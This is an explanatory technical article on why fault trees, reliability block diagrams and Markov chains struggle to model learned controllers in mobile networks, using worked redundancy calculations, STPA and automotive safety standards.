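# Why fault trees, block diagrams and Markov models fall short for AI-driven control loops

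## The classical methods and the AI-driven control loop

Reliability engineers predict how often a system will fail and how long it will stay out of action. They usually split the system into parts, find a failure rate for each part, and combine the rates into a figure for the whole, mostly using one of three methods. A reliability block diagram shows components in series and in parallel, and engineers use it to compute the reliability of the system. A fault tree traces one unwanted event down through AND and OR gates to the faults that could produce it. A continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC) represents the system as moving between listed states, such as "working" and "under repair", at given rates.

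Fault trees, block diagrams and Markov models are decades old and still in daily use. Aircraft makers and nuclear regulators rely on fault trees, and telecommunications engineers use all three methods to estimate whether a network will deliver the uptime its operator has promised. These networks are now starting to leave some control decisions to software whose rules were learned from data rather than written by engineers.

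*Reliability and Resilience of AI-Driven Critical Network Infrastructure under Cyber-Physical Threats* (Lizos, Maglaras and colleagues, 2025) calls fault trees, block diagrams and the mean time between failures "ill-suited" to AI-driven critical networks, because these tools mostly model faults in single components and leave out attacks on the learned models and their data. It adds that fault trees, block diagrams and continuous-time Markov chains (CTMCs) do not capture the control loops that AI introduces.

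Whether they are right depends on what the methods take as given, and a small example brings that out better than a catalogue would.

### Failure rate, MTBF and availability

The terms "failure" and "fault" are used here as *Reliability and Availability in Virtualized Networks* (Di Mauro, Cerroni and colleagues, 2025) finds them used in most of the network literature. A failure is the event in which a service stops working correctly, and a fault is its presumed cause. A component fault is a defect or breakdown in one identifiable part, such as a dead server or a cut fibre.

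Reliability, R(t), is the probability that a system runs from time zero to time t without failing. The failure rate, λ, is the expected number of failures per unit of operating time. If λ stays constant, then

R(t) = exp(−λt)

and the mean time between failures (MTBF) is 1/λ. Some authors write MTTF, mean time to failure, for the same quantity. Ahmed, Hasan and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability Modeling and Analysis of Communication Networks*, keep MTTF for equipment that nobody repairs and MTBF for equipment that somebody does. They also give a simple estimate of λ: run ten routers for 500 hours each, count two failures, and divide. Two failures in 5,000 router-hours make 0.0004 per hour, or an MTBF of 2,500 hours. (The paper prints 0.004, having lost a zero.)

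An MTBF is easy to misread as a lifespan. A controller with an MTBF of 10,000 hours (a little under 14 months) has only a 37 per cent chance of running that long without a failure, since exp(−1) is 0.37. Its chance of running for a full year without a failure is 42 per cent. Half of a large batch will fail within about 6,900 hours.

These formulas depend on the constant failure rate. The exponential distribution is the only lifetime distribution that has one, according to *Exponential*, a chapter of the online statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards agency. The constant rate makes a component memoryless, so a controller that has run for three years is exactly as likely to survive the next month as a new one. The failure rate of real equipment tends to follow a "bathtub" curve, which starts high, falls to a long flat stretch, and rises at the end as parts wear out. The exponential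 formula describes the flat stretch, where most equipment spends most of its life.

In NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) explain that using a constant failure rate means assuming that parts do not age and that early testing has removed every weak one. Their Space Shuttle data show that this holds for some machines but not others. The main engines had a flat failure rate at least until the solid rocket boosters separated, while the boosters followed something much more like the bathtub curve. Di Mauro and colleagues also apply the curve to software, giving inadequately updated programs as an example of wear-out. The curve is a looser fit there, because the code itself does not wear out but the world around it changes.

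Reliability stops counting at the first failure. Availability, the share of time a system is able to do its job, takes repair into account:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + mean repair time)

MTBF here covers only operating time. The telecommunications industry often quotes availability in "nines". Three nines, or 99.9 per cent, allow 8.76 hours of downtime a year, and five nines allow 5.26 minutes. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has adopted both the reliability and the availability formulas in its standards for networks that run as software.

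### Two redundant controllers, worked three ways

Suppose an operator installs two identical controllers, either of which can run the network alone. Each has an MTBF of 10,000 hours and takes 8 hours on average to repair. The failure rate λ is then 0.0001 per hour, and the repair rate μ is 0.125 per hour. One controller alone has an availability of 10,000/10,008, or about 0.9992, so it is down for about seven hours a year.

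In a block diagram the controllers are two boxes on parallel lines that meet at both ends. The system works if a path of working boxes leads from one end to the other, so it is down only when both boxes are down. If the two fail and recover independently, their unavailabilities multiply:

0.0008 × 0.0008 = 0.00000064

That is 6.4 parts in 10 million, so the second controller cuts downtime from seven hours a year to about 20 seconds.

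Boxes in series must all work, so their availabilities multiply instead. If a single network switch with an availability of 99.99 per cent sits in front of the pair, expected downtime rises to about 53 minutes a year, nearly all of it due to the switch. An arrangement that needs, say, two working units out of three lies between series and parallel and has its own formula. Much of the method's appeal is that engineers can nest these patterns to describe a whole data centre.

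The block diagram is harder to date than the other two methods. The US military's Reliability Analysis Center and its successors have published guidance on it since the 1960s, and an international standard, IEC 1078, describes it formally. ETSI's reliability documents for telecommunications also use it, although Di Mauro and colleagues complain that these documents neither cover detailed methods nor endorse particular tools.

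A fault tree starts from the opposite end. The analyst writes down the unwanted outcome, or top event, here "no controller is working", and asks for its immediate, necessary and sufficient causes. There are two, "controller A is down" and "controller B is down", and both must hold, so an AND gate joins them. These are the basic events, the lowest entries in the tree, and each needs a probability. For a component in continuous operation Stamatelatos and colleagues give the unavailability as

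λτ / (1 + λτ)

where τ is the average repair time. With λτ = 0.0008 the result is again just under 0.0008. The AND gate multiplies the two values and returns the same 6.4 in 10 million.

The two methods agree because a block diagram and a fault tree express the same logic, the first in terms of success and the second in terms of failure. Parallel boxes in the diagram become an AND gate in the tree, and boxes in series become an OR gate. The tree also provides a list of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. With the switch included, the example has two minimal cut sets, which are the switch failing alone and the two controllers failing together. Adding the probabilities of the cut sets approximates the top event's probability well as long as the basic events are rare.

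Large fault trees have produced more than a million cut sets, so software discards the least likely ones. The analysis is worth the effort because it can help a manager decide where to spend money. In many past studies, according to Stamatelatos and colleagues, fewer than a fifth of the basic events accounted for over nine-tenths of the top event's probability.

H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree in 1962 for a US Air Force study of the Minuteman missile's launch control system, and Boeing was applying it to civil aircraft by about 1966. An early calculation gave astronauts such a low chance of reaching the Moon and returning that NASA abandoned numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986, while the nuclear industry persisted with it. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) grew out of a course that the US Nuclear Regulatory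 Commission had run since 1975, and it became the leading text on the subject. Fault trees are still standard in nuclear safety and civil aviation, and the method has its own international standard, IEC 61025.

The Markov chain takes more work because the analyst must list the states the pair can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. Three states are enough: two controllers working, one working, and none working. The software maker PTC uses the same three-state chain in its product documentation. The pair moves from the first state to the second at rate 2λ, since either controller may fail. It then either moves to the third state at rate λ or returns to the first at rate μ. When both controllers are down and both are under repair, the pair returns to the second state at rate 2μ.

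In the long run the pair must enter each state as often as it leaves it. Write P2, P1 and P0 for the shares of time with two, one and no controllers working. The balance equations are

2λ · P2 = μ · P1

λ · P1 = 2μ · P0

P2 + P1 + P0 = 1

The first two lines give P1 = 2(λ/μ) · P2 and P0 = (λ/μ)² · P2. Putting these into the third gives

P0 = (λ / (λ + μ))²

and λ/(λ + μ) is just the unavailability of a single controller. The chain has reproduced the square that the other two methods started from.

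| Controllers working | Share of time | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.998402 | 8,746 hours |
| One | 0.001597 | 14 hours |
| None | 0.00000064 | 20 seconds |

Stamatelatos and colleagues also report that the Markov chain and the fault tree give identical results for a computer with three processors, two memories and one bus, and that the fault tree is quicker to solve.

One reason to use the Markov chain is that it also shows how often outages occur and how long they last. The pair enters the bottom state at a rate of λ · P1, about once in 6.3 million hours, and stays there for four hours on average. Twenty seconds of downtime a year therefore means a four-hour outage roughly every 715 years. No operator will ever check that figure against experience, and it depends entirely on the two controllers failing independently. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to treat a top-event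 probability of one in a billion or less as fictitious, a sign that the tree has missed a more likely cause of the same event. The pair's figure is not quite that small, but the advice is still relevant.

The chain can also model repairs that depend on each other, which a plain product of probabilities cannot. Suppose the operator has only one technician, who repairs one controller at a time. The controllers still fail independently, but the rate out of the bottom state falls from 2μ to μ, and expected downtime doubles to about 40 seconds a year.

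The order of events can matter as well. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a main unit with a spare and a switch that brings the spare into service. If the switch breaks after the spare has taken over, the system keeps running. If it breaks before the main unit fails, the spare cannot take over. An ordinary AND gate treats both sequences alike, while a Markov chain gives them separate states.

Network engineers use this freedom. One model that Di Mauro and colleagues describe follows a hypervisor, the software that lets several virtual machines share a server, through five states: working, failed but undetected, failed and detected, waiting for a technician, and under repair. Once the failure is detected, the system reboots the hypervisor. The reboot succeeds with a certain probability, and if it fails, a technician has to come and repair the hypervisor.

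Markov models use the oldest mathematics of the three methods. Andrey Markov described his chains in 1906, Andrey Kolmogorov worked out the continuous-time theory in 1931, and reliability engineers adopted it after the Second World War. Di Mauro and colleagues call the continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC) one of the most versatile tools in the field, and cite recent examples that model 5G base stations, server clusters and backup schemes.

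### Inside an AI-driven control loop

The boxes in these diagrams used to represent physical equipment in a rack. A modern mobile network consists largely of network functions, units with a defined task that now usually run as software. In the core of a 5G network, one function registers phones and tracks them as they move, another sets up their data sessions, and a third forwards the packets. Because these functions are programs on ordinary servers, the operator's management software can start more of them, move them to other servers or shut them down while the network is running.

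*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes the Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN), an architecture that replaces the closed control systems of individual equipment vendors with open interfaces and a programmable radio controller. The controller comes in two versions. One handles slower tasks, such as long-term policy and the maintenance of machine-learning models. The near-real-time version makes faster adjustments through control applications called xApps, which independent developers can write.

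An xApp works in a loop. For example, a hypothetical but typical xApp might balance traffic between two neighbouring cells, North and South. It first measures how much radio capacity each cell is using, which is 90 per cent for North and 40 per cent for South, and collects reports from phones on how strongly they receive each cell.

Next it decides. An older controller would apply a rule written by an engineer, such as "above 80 per cent load, hand phones over one step sooner". A learned controller applies a function that its developers fitted to data. The function may take in dozens of measurements and return a new handover threshold, and it may contain no single line that a human could read as the reason for the change.

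The radio controller then sends the new threshold to the base station, and phones near the boundary move from North to South. When the xApp measures again shortly afterwards, both cells are at 65 per cent.

That second measurement closes the loop. The load that the xApp reads depends partly on its own last decision and partly on people who have walked into the area or started a video call. Other xApps may also have affected it, for instance one that saves energy by cutting capacity and so works against the traffic balancer. The xApp then bases its next decision on this load. Some learned controllers also keep adjusting their decision rule as these results come in.

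Closed loops are not new to telecommunications. Belter and Głąbowski trace the pattern to MAPE-K, an influential scheme that monitors, analyses, plans and executes using a shared store of knowledge. Early versions ran complicated procedures without human help, but people had designed their reasoning. Now the deciding step comes from training, and many such loops can run side by side on the same network.

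If the two redundant controllers in the worked example are the two servers that host this xApp, the 20 seconds a year is the time when neither server is running. The calculation treats the rest of the year as success, whatever thresholds the xApp sends out. It correctly gives server downtime, but an operator needs to know much more than that to estimate how often subscribers will lose service.

### Five assumptions behind the numbers

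The calculation for the pair of servers worked because the example met five unstated conditions. These are reasonable, or close to it, for two servers with decent repair records, but each needs checking for the control loop that runs on those servers.

- Failures sit in components. Every block, basic event and downward jump in the example was a breakdown in one identifiable part, and each part was either working or not. This is the normal practice. *Static* fault trees, as *A compositional semantics for Repairable Fault Trees with general distributions* (2019) describes the standard kind, have basic events that usually represent the failure of a physical component. The practice does have some give in it: Stamatelatos and colleagues allow human and software errors as basic events too. But they generally stop at the level of major components such as valves and pumps, because below that level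 the data run out.

- Each component has a stable failure rate. Somebody must be able to measure λ, and the value must still hold during the period of the forecast. NASA's handbook ranks the possible sources, from records of the same component on actual missions at the top down to general reliability handbooks at the bottom. All of them presuppose that the component in the records and the component in the forecast are, for practical purposes, the same thing.

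- Failures are independent, or the analyst knows how they depend on one another. Squaring 0.0008 was legitimate only because one controller's breakdown had no bearing on the other's. If whatever stops one controller always stops the other as well, the pair is no better than a single machine, and the 20 seconds go back to being seven hours. Engineers have known about such common-cause failures for a long time. They add them to the tree as separate basic events, or to the chain as a direct jump from two working controllers to none. Either way they need a number for how often it happens.

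- The structure is fixed and has no loops. A fault tree runs in one direction, from causes up to the top event, and feedback would make a failure its own cause. Stamatelatos and colleagues deal with this by cutting the loop. When a controller and an engine exchange signals, the tree for the controller includes breakdowns inside the engine, but leaves out engine trouble that began with a bad signal from the controller. Markov chains are more forgiving, since a system can return to a state it has left. Even so, the analyst draws the states and the arrows once, and in the standard version the rates on the arrows stay constant as well.

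- The listed states are enough to predict what follows. In a CTMC the next move depends on the present state and on nothing that came before it. Taken literally, this means that a controller whose repair began seven hours ago still has an expected eight hours to go, the same as one that broke down a minute ago. For long-run averages this often does little harm. If some piece of history does matter, the remedy is to write it into the states, and the price is size. Zeller and Montrone (2021), in *Combination of Component Fault Trees and Markov Chains*, two Siemens engineers working on software-controlled systems, describe the bind: fault trees cannot express the order of events or behaviour that depends on the system's state, and Markov chains can, but they grow exponentially. Twenty parts that are each either up or down already make more than a million combinations, so an analyst has to choose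 early on which parts of the past to leave out.

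## Fault trees and failures in which no component is broken

Every branch of a fault tree ends in a basic event. The tree's probability calculation works only if an analyst can name each of these events, tell whether it has happened, and give it a probability that is a property of the part. "The server is down" meets these conditions. Anyone can check whether it has happened, and an identical server in another building will be down for roughly the same share of the year, so engineers can pool repair records from many sites into one failure rate.

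A bad decision by a learned controller fits a fault tree much less well. Suppose the cell called North transmits on two carriers (separate blocks of radio spectrum). The low-frequency carrier reaches every house in the cell. The high-frequency carrier can handle more traffic, but its signal fades well before the edge. At night an energy-saving xApp switches one of them off. The few phones in use are usually close to the mast, so the xApp switches off the low-frequency carrier and nobody notices. One August night, a harvest crew is working at the edge of the cell. Their half-dozen phones shift the measurements slightly, but the xApp still switches off the low-frequency carrier, and the crew loses service.

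The xApp's weights, the numbers that its developers fixed in training, were the same on both nights. Nothing broke, so a technician has nothing to repair. Restarting the program would load the same weights, and a new server would compute the same command from the same measurements. The usual formula for a basic event's unavailability requires a breakdown rate and a repair time, and this event has neither. Its probability depends on how often people work at the edge of the cell at night, so it would be different for the same xApp in a city centre than on this farmland.

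Ordinary software has much the same problem. Thomas (2018), in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, told the US nuclear regulator that investigators had traced most software-related accidents to flaws in the requirements, though the supporting studies date from 1993 to 2004. An engineer can compare a handwritten rule with what the operator wanted, but the xApp has no readable rule. Nobody wrote down the right decision for every combination of measurements either, so it is often unclear what would count as a faulty one.

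### A tree for one wrong command

Take as the top event "North loses service because the controller switched off the wrong carrier". Four possible causes are easy to write down:

- a memory error on the server corrupted the command
- the link to the base station garbled it
- the base station received the right command and switched off the other carrier
- a broken counter in the base station gave the xApp false measurements

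Each of these events is the failure of a specific part, and the operator or the vendor could estimate a rate for it. They go under an OR gate with one more event, in which the xApp received correct measurements, ran properly, and ordered the wrong carrier switched off.

In classical fault tree analysis, the handbook by Vesely and colleagues uses the term "command fault" for a component that works properly but at the wrong time or place because of a signal from elsewhere. Their example is a bridge that opens because its attendant gave an untimely command. North's low-frequency carrier is in the same position, so the term seems to cover it. The analyst is supposed to follow such a signal upstream to something that is itself at fault. Here the signal leads back to the xApp and then to the measurements, which were correct, so the analyst finds no fault.

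The tree can be extended one level further. The wrong command had two causes, which an AND gate can join: the weights turn this pattern of measurements into "switch off the low-frequency carrier", and the pattern occurred. Neither is a fault. The weights have had that property since training ended, so its probability is 1. The pattern came from a crew bringing in the harvest, a normal event, which fault trees can represent with a house-shaped symbol.

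The fault tree would need too many house events (conditions expected in normal operation) for the analyst to list. A campsite at the edge of the cell needs its own branch, and so does a night-time road diversion. An engineer can list the handful of ways a valve can fail from experience, but for the xApp, the analyst would need every pattern of measurements on which the learned function picks the wrong carrier, and an operator who had that list would use it to correct the function.

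### Leveson's accident model

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued since the early 2000s that the problem with fault trees starts with the theory of accidents they are based on. Leveson (2013), in *STPA Primer*, says that traditional hazard analysis is based on reliability theory, and her own method on systems theory. In her account, safety is a property of the whole system, unlike reliability, which a single part can have, because parts that all meet their specifications can still interact in a way that causes an accident. Her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), therefore treats an accident as a failure of control, in which the people, programs and rules that should have kept the system within safe limits did not do so.

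*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) lists the assumptions of the older chain-of-events model. Its events are faults, meaning departures from intended or specified behaviour, and each is either true or false. Effects run in one direction without loops, and the model leaves out the reasons for a decision. The xApp's command does not meet this definition of an event, because it departs from no written specification.

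Thomas's main example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The legs unfolded during the descent, as planned. The jolt shook the footpad sensors, within design limits, and they sent the computer a brief signal, as required. The computer interpreted this as touchdown and shut down the engines, as specified. The lander fell and hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour. It sent no data during the descent, so this is only the most probable cause.

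A fault tree analyst who started from "engines stop too early" could have worked back to "false touchdown signal", but only if somebody thought of that event. In Thomas's account, the sequence matched none of the failures defined for the hardware or the software, so a review of either one found nothing wrong. According to slides hosted by SPRi, a South Korean software policy institute, mechanical engineers had noticed the stray signals but did not tell the systems engineers in time.

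*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a more recent case from Google Maps, in which a program copies road closures from an outside supplier onto the map. The program compares the supplier's latest list with the previous one and sends the map only the differences. Suppose the command to close 25th Street never takes effect. At the next comparison, 25th Street is on both lists, so the program finds no difference and never sends the command again, and the map keeps showing the closed street as open.

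Klein and colleagues conclude that no component failed. That is slightly overstated, because one command was lost, and a fault tree could include that loss as a basic event. The worse problem is the design, which assumed that the map always matched the last list and so made a momentary loss permanent. The Google team found the flaw in the design documents before it had caused any incident.

The frequency of such accidents is harder to establish. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) state in the USENIX article *The Evolution of SRE at Google* that most accidents in complex systems come from interactions among components that all work as designed, but they give no count. The individual cases are convincing, but they cannot show what share of a mobile network's outages a fault tree would miss.

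### STPA on the same carrier

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis that Leveson built on this model. A team uses it to look for unsafe control actions rather than broken parts, and can do so with pencil and paper.

The team begins with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept. For North, these might be a subscriber being unable to reach the emergency services and an operator breaking an uptime promise. The team then identifies hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. Here the hazard is that there are phones in a part of the cell that no active carrier reaches. This hazard can last for hours without doing harm if nobody makes a call, and someone could still correct it during that time.

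The team then draws the control structure. Engineers set the policy, the xApp sends commands to the base station, and the base station returns measurements of traffic and signal strength. Each controller has a process model, which represents whatever it controls. Leveson, following the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, lists four conditions for controlling a process: a goal, a means of acting, a model of the process, and a way of observing its state. The team can check every loop in the drawing against these conditions.

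It then takes each control action and works through the four ways in which it can be unsafe.

| How the action is unsafe | "Switch off the low-frequency carrier" |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The site is running on batteries, the xApp leaves the carrier on, and the whole site goes dark sooner |
| Given when harmful | The xApp switches the carrier off while phones beyond the reach of the other carrier depend on it |
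| Wrong time or order | The xApp switches the carrier off before the base station has moved its phones elsewhere |
| Wrong duration | The xApp keeps the carrier off after the first commuters reach the edge of the cell |

The fault tree above covers only the harmful command. Each unsafe action can be restated as a requirement. For example, the xApp must not switch off a carrier while any phone has no alternative to it.

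The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. STPA calls these explanations loss scenarios. For the harvest crew, the xApp might have received accurate signal reports but given them too little weight because such nights were rare in its training data. The reports might also never have arrived, because a phone that is switched on but idle does not send them. The edge of the cell would then look empty, and Ashby's condition about observing the state would fail. The team also considers what could go wrong after the xApp orders the carrier back on. The base station might reject the command because it is in the middle of a software update, or it might receive the command but take several minutes to start the carrier.

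Something very like the bad-feedback scenario has happened at Google. In the USENIX article, Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe a program that reduces the computing quota of any service that consistently uses less than its allowance. In 2021 the program received a figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a new quota well below what the service was using. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could object, but it notified nobody. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage. Holthaus describes what appears to be the same incident in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* and gives the delay as 30 days. The program worked as designed on incorrect data, although it was not a learned controller. The engineers had given far more thought to its calculations than to the data going into them.

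STPA is less useful for analysing the learned function itself. The team can write "gives too little weight to weak signals from the edge", but the control structure will not show which patterns of measurements cause this. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies the method to the system around a model and leaves the model's inner workings to a separate field of research. There are gaps at the system level too. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, agree with Leveson that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. But their STPA-based framework covers one simple control loop, and they leave systems with several AI agents and systems that change their own training for later work.

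### Google's evidence, and the missing probabilities

Google first used STPA in 2020. The best-known result comes from *STPA at Google*, which Tim Falzone and John Thomas wrote for the company in 2021. As Mylius quotes it, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding them at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for less than one engineer-year of work, but the estimate is a judgement made in hindsight by a Google engineer and an academic who teaches the method. A stronger test would be to have a second pair of engineers analyse the same system with a fault tree, in the same amount of time, and compare the results.

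Later reports are consistent with this, though they also come from inside the company. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that an analysis takes some engineer-weeks and that the work has so far yielded hundreds of scenarios. Klein and colleagues spent 26 engineer-hours on the road-closure system and estimate that fixing the flaw after launch would have taken months.

The method has been harder to pass on. Holthaus reports that about half of those who registered for Google's first three-day workshop turned up, and that most attendees to date have not gone on to analyse their own systems. Drawing a control structure at the right level of detail takes practice, and trainees struggled with it even in a two-day course. Google has also kept its older methods. Its *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026) lists Google Maps, Google Cloud and Waymo as users of STPA and still calls component-level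 analysis valuable.

The same presentation includes a test that would suit a learned controller. A customer tells a bank's AI agent, "If I save $500 this month, I'll buy that $2,000 laptop." The unsafe control action is a payment the customer has not confirmed, and the engineers run the conversation to see whether the agent makes one. Such a test can show that an unsafe action is possible, but estimating how often it will happen takes many more runs on realistic inputs.

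STPA produces no probabilities, and its lists can become very long. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) applied a modified version to a simple app that recommends walking trails, using a language model for much of the work. They obtained 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. Developers have to rank these 50 by judgement because the method doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Mylius defends this for cases where data are sparse and the possible harm is severe, since a calculated figure may then be of little use. A network operator still needs a figure, because it has promised one to its customers.

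### How the standards treat the gap

Carmakers met this problem before telecommunications operators did. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. In 2022 ISO published a companion standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without a malfunction. It attributes them to "functional insufficiency", meaning that the system works as built but its design does not cover the situation. The insufficiency may lie in the specification or in what the equipment can do, and the circumstance that exposes it is called a "triggering condition". In North, the insufficiency is in the weights and the triggering condition is the harvest crew.

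ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Much of the work it prescribes is finding hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet, and an annex shows how to use STPA for this. Manufacturers set their own criteria for how much risk may remain.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 separates "output insufficiencies" of the AI from systematic errors and random hardware faults, which is close to the distinction that limited the fault tree for North.

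ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, is the main document for other industries. It sorts AI technology into three classes, depending on whether existing functional safety standards can cover it fully, only with extra measures, or not at all. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements, which ISO and IEC have been drafting separately as ISO/IEC TS 22440. The road-vehicle documents do not bind network operators, but operators could easily adopt their vocabulary.

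### "Wrong command" as a basic event

Defenders of fault trees can argue that the method already covers failures in which no component is broken. Stamatelatos and colleagues accept human and software errors as basic events, and an operator who presses the wrong button is not a broken part either. On this view, the analyst can treat "xApp orders the wrong carrier off" as a basic event and give it a probability without analysing its causes.

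This works, and it is useful. Suppose that the xApp gives the wrong command on one night in 500, and that the four hardware and link faults together cause the same outage on one night in 100,000. The OR gate adds them:

0.002 + 0.00001 = 0.00201

The xApp's decisions account for 99.5 per cent of the total, so better servers would barely reduce it. Engineers can also use the tree to calculate how much a safeguard would help. If an independent check blocks nine out of ten wrong commands, the xApp's contribution falls to 0.0002 and the total to 0.00021, or about one night in 4,800.

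The drawback is that nearly all of the answer now depends on one number that comes from outside the tree. That number also depends on where the xApp is used. One night in 500 may be right for a farming district in August but far too high for a city centre, and an average over a thousand cells may not describe any of them. Retraining the xApp makes the old figure obsolete. The value of the safeguard also depends on its independence from the xApp, and a check that reads the same signal reports will probably miss the same harvest crew.

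The single entry also combines causes that need different remedies. If the learned function gave too little weight to good reports, its developers need more training data from nights like that one. If the idle phones sent no reports, more data of the same kind will not help, and the network needs another way to detect them. STPA separates the two cases but gives no probability for either. An analyst can use STPA to find the branches and then a fault tree to quantify them, if someone can estimate how often a learned controller gives a wrong command.

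## MTBF and the search for a learned controller's failure rate

For electronics, such an estimate usually comes from counting failures. Idaho National Laboratory gathered many of these counts for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published them in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026). In one of them, an American aviation database lists 67 computer-related incidents over about 336 million hours of service between 1980 and 2004. That is about 0.2 failures per million hours, or an MTBF of five million hours. Reporting was voluntary, so the true rate is probably higher. Another source in the same review gives about 1.5 failures per million hours for the processor module of an industrial controller, or an MTBF of 76 years.

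MTBF figures describe the flat middle of the bathtub curve. Many failures during this period have external causes, such as voltage surges or stray particles of radiation, which are as likely to occur in the fourth year as in the second. Thousands of copies of a component also share one design and work in much the same conditions, so an engineer can pool their operating hours to estimate a failure rate and expect it to hold for the next copy.

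### The operational profile

A program's faults are present from the start. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli say that a program, taken by itself, is simply correct or incorrect. Chance enters through the inputs. If each input has the same small probability p of producing a failure, and K inputs arrive per hour, the probability of at least one failure by time t is

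1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − exp(−Kpt)

This is the exponential formula again, with λ = Kp. A program can therefore have a failure rate and an MTBF, but p is an average over whatever inputs its surroundings supply. Write w₁, w₂ and so on for the share of inputs of each kind, and p₁, p₂ and so on for the chance of failure on each kind. Then

λ = K × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)

The set of shares is the operational profile. Training fixes a learned controller's p values, and where the operator installs it determines the shares.

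Suppose the energy-saving xApp makes one decision a night. It switches off the wrong carrier on one in ten nights when the only phones in use are at the edge of the cell, and on one in 100,000 other nights. The same program, with the same weights, then has very different failure rates in three cells that differ in how often the only phones in use are at the edge.

| Cell | Share of nights with phones only at the edge | Wrong commands |
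|---|---|---|
| City centre | 0.01 per cent | One in 50,000 nights (137 years) |
| Farmland | 2 per cent | One in 500 nights |
| Campsite at the edge | 30 per cent | One in 33 nights |

Unlike the maker of a power supply, the xApp's vendor cannot print an MTBF on the data sheet without also stating the profile. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the same point about ordinary programs in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They noted that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

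The profile also helps with an old disagreement in the nuclear industry, which the NRC review describes. Many engineers hold that a design error can't be given a probability, because the failure is certain once its trigger occurs. Risk analysts estimate one anyway, from data, models or expert judgement. Both positions make sense for the xApp, because its chance of failure is either 0 or 1 for one exact pattern of measurements, and the randomness comes from how often the bad patterns turn up.

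If somebody could measure the p values separately, an operator could reweight them for each network. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) do this for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. They divide the space of possible inputs into small regions, estimate how reliably the classifier gives the right label in each, and weight the regions by the operational profile. This gives a probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level. So far they have shown it on simplified cases. A network controller would be harder to assess because, unlike the right label for a picture of a stop sign, the right carrier to switch off may depend on calls that nobody has made yet.

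Even in a single cell, the exponential formula needs a steady profile. The farmland figure is a yearly average, and the August rate will be well above it. Butler and Finelli warn that when p changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each period, which takes even more testing. Retraining also changes the p values.

### The exponential model of Lizos and colleagues

Lizos and colleagues, who call the classical methods ill-suited, still calculate reliability with the classical formulas. In their paper, which they submitted to a reliability journal in October 2025, every subsystem has a reliability of exp(−λt). For the AI they use a rate λ_AI that combines misclassifications with the effects of adversarial attacks, "as estimated from simulation traces". With λ_phy as the rate for the physical infrastructure, the reliability score is

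R(t) = exp(−λ_AI t) × exp(−λ_phy t)

In block-diagram terms, these are two boxes in series, and their failure rates simply add up.

For redundant controllers they use the standard k-out-of-n formula, which gives the probability that at least k of n units are still working:

R_sys(t) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × (e^(−λt))^j × (1 − e^(−λt))^(n−j)

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units from n. The formula requires the units to fail independently, and the paper also gives them all the same λ. The paper acknowledges that a coordinated attack breaks the independence, and it handles this by adding a separate term for the expected damage from attacks, leaving the formula unchanged.

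An exponential distribution of time to failure may be suitable, since a steady stream of inputs produces one. The failure rate, λ_AI, is hard to estimate because simulator traces measure the controller only under the simulator's operational profile. The text gives no value for λ_AI.

The main proposal is a set of safeguards. Several differently trained controllers vote on each change, which helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Fixed rules block any change that would overload a link or alter too much of the configuration at once. If service still deteriorates, the system returns to the last good configuration and limits how quickly the AI can issue new commands.

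Two sets of experiments tested this framework. The first used the network simulator ns-3, with 50 connected devices, five edge servers, three edge controllers and a core network. The attacks flooded the servers with traffic, injected false data into the devices' reports, or poisoned the models that detect anomalies. The results are averages over 20 runs of 5,000 seconds each. The second set combined an attack with a physical fault, such as a cut fibre, in a software-defined network, a radio access network and a data centre. The baselines were a conventional 5G network with fault-tolerant switching and a detector that relies on a fixed list of known attacks.

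| Measure during attacks | Proposed framework | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability up to 4,000 seconds | Above 0.9 | Falls below 0.85 |
| Resilience index (1 means no loss of performance) | About 0.9 | About 0.75 |
| Delay | Below 80 milliseconds | Peaks above 200 milliseconds |
| Packet loss | 4–5 per cent | 15–18 per cent |
| Time to detect an attack | 3 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Time to recover | 8 minutes | 45 minutes |

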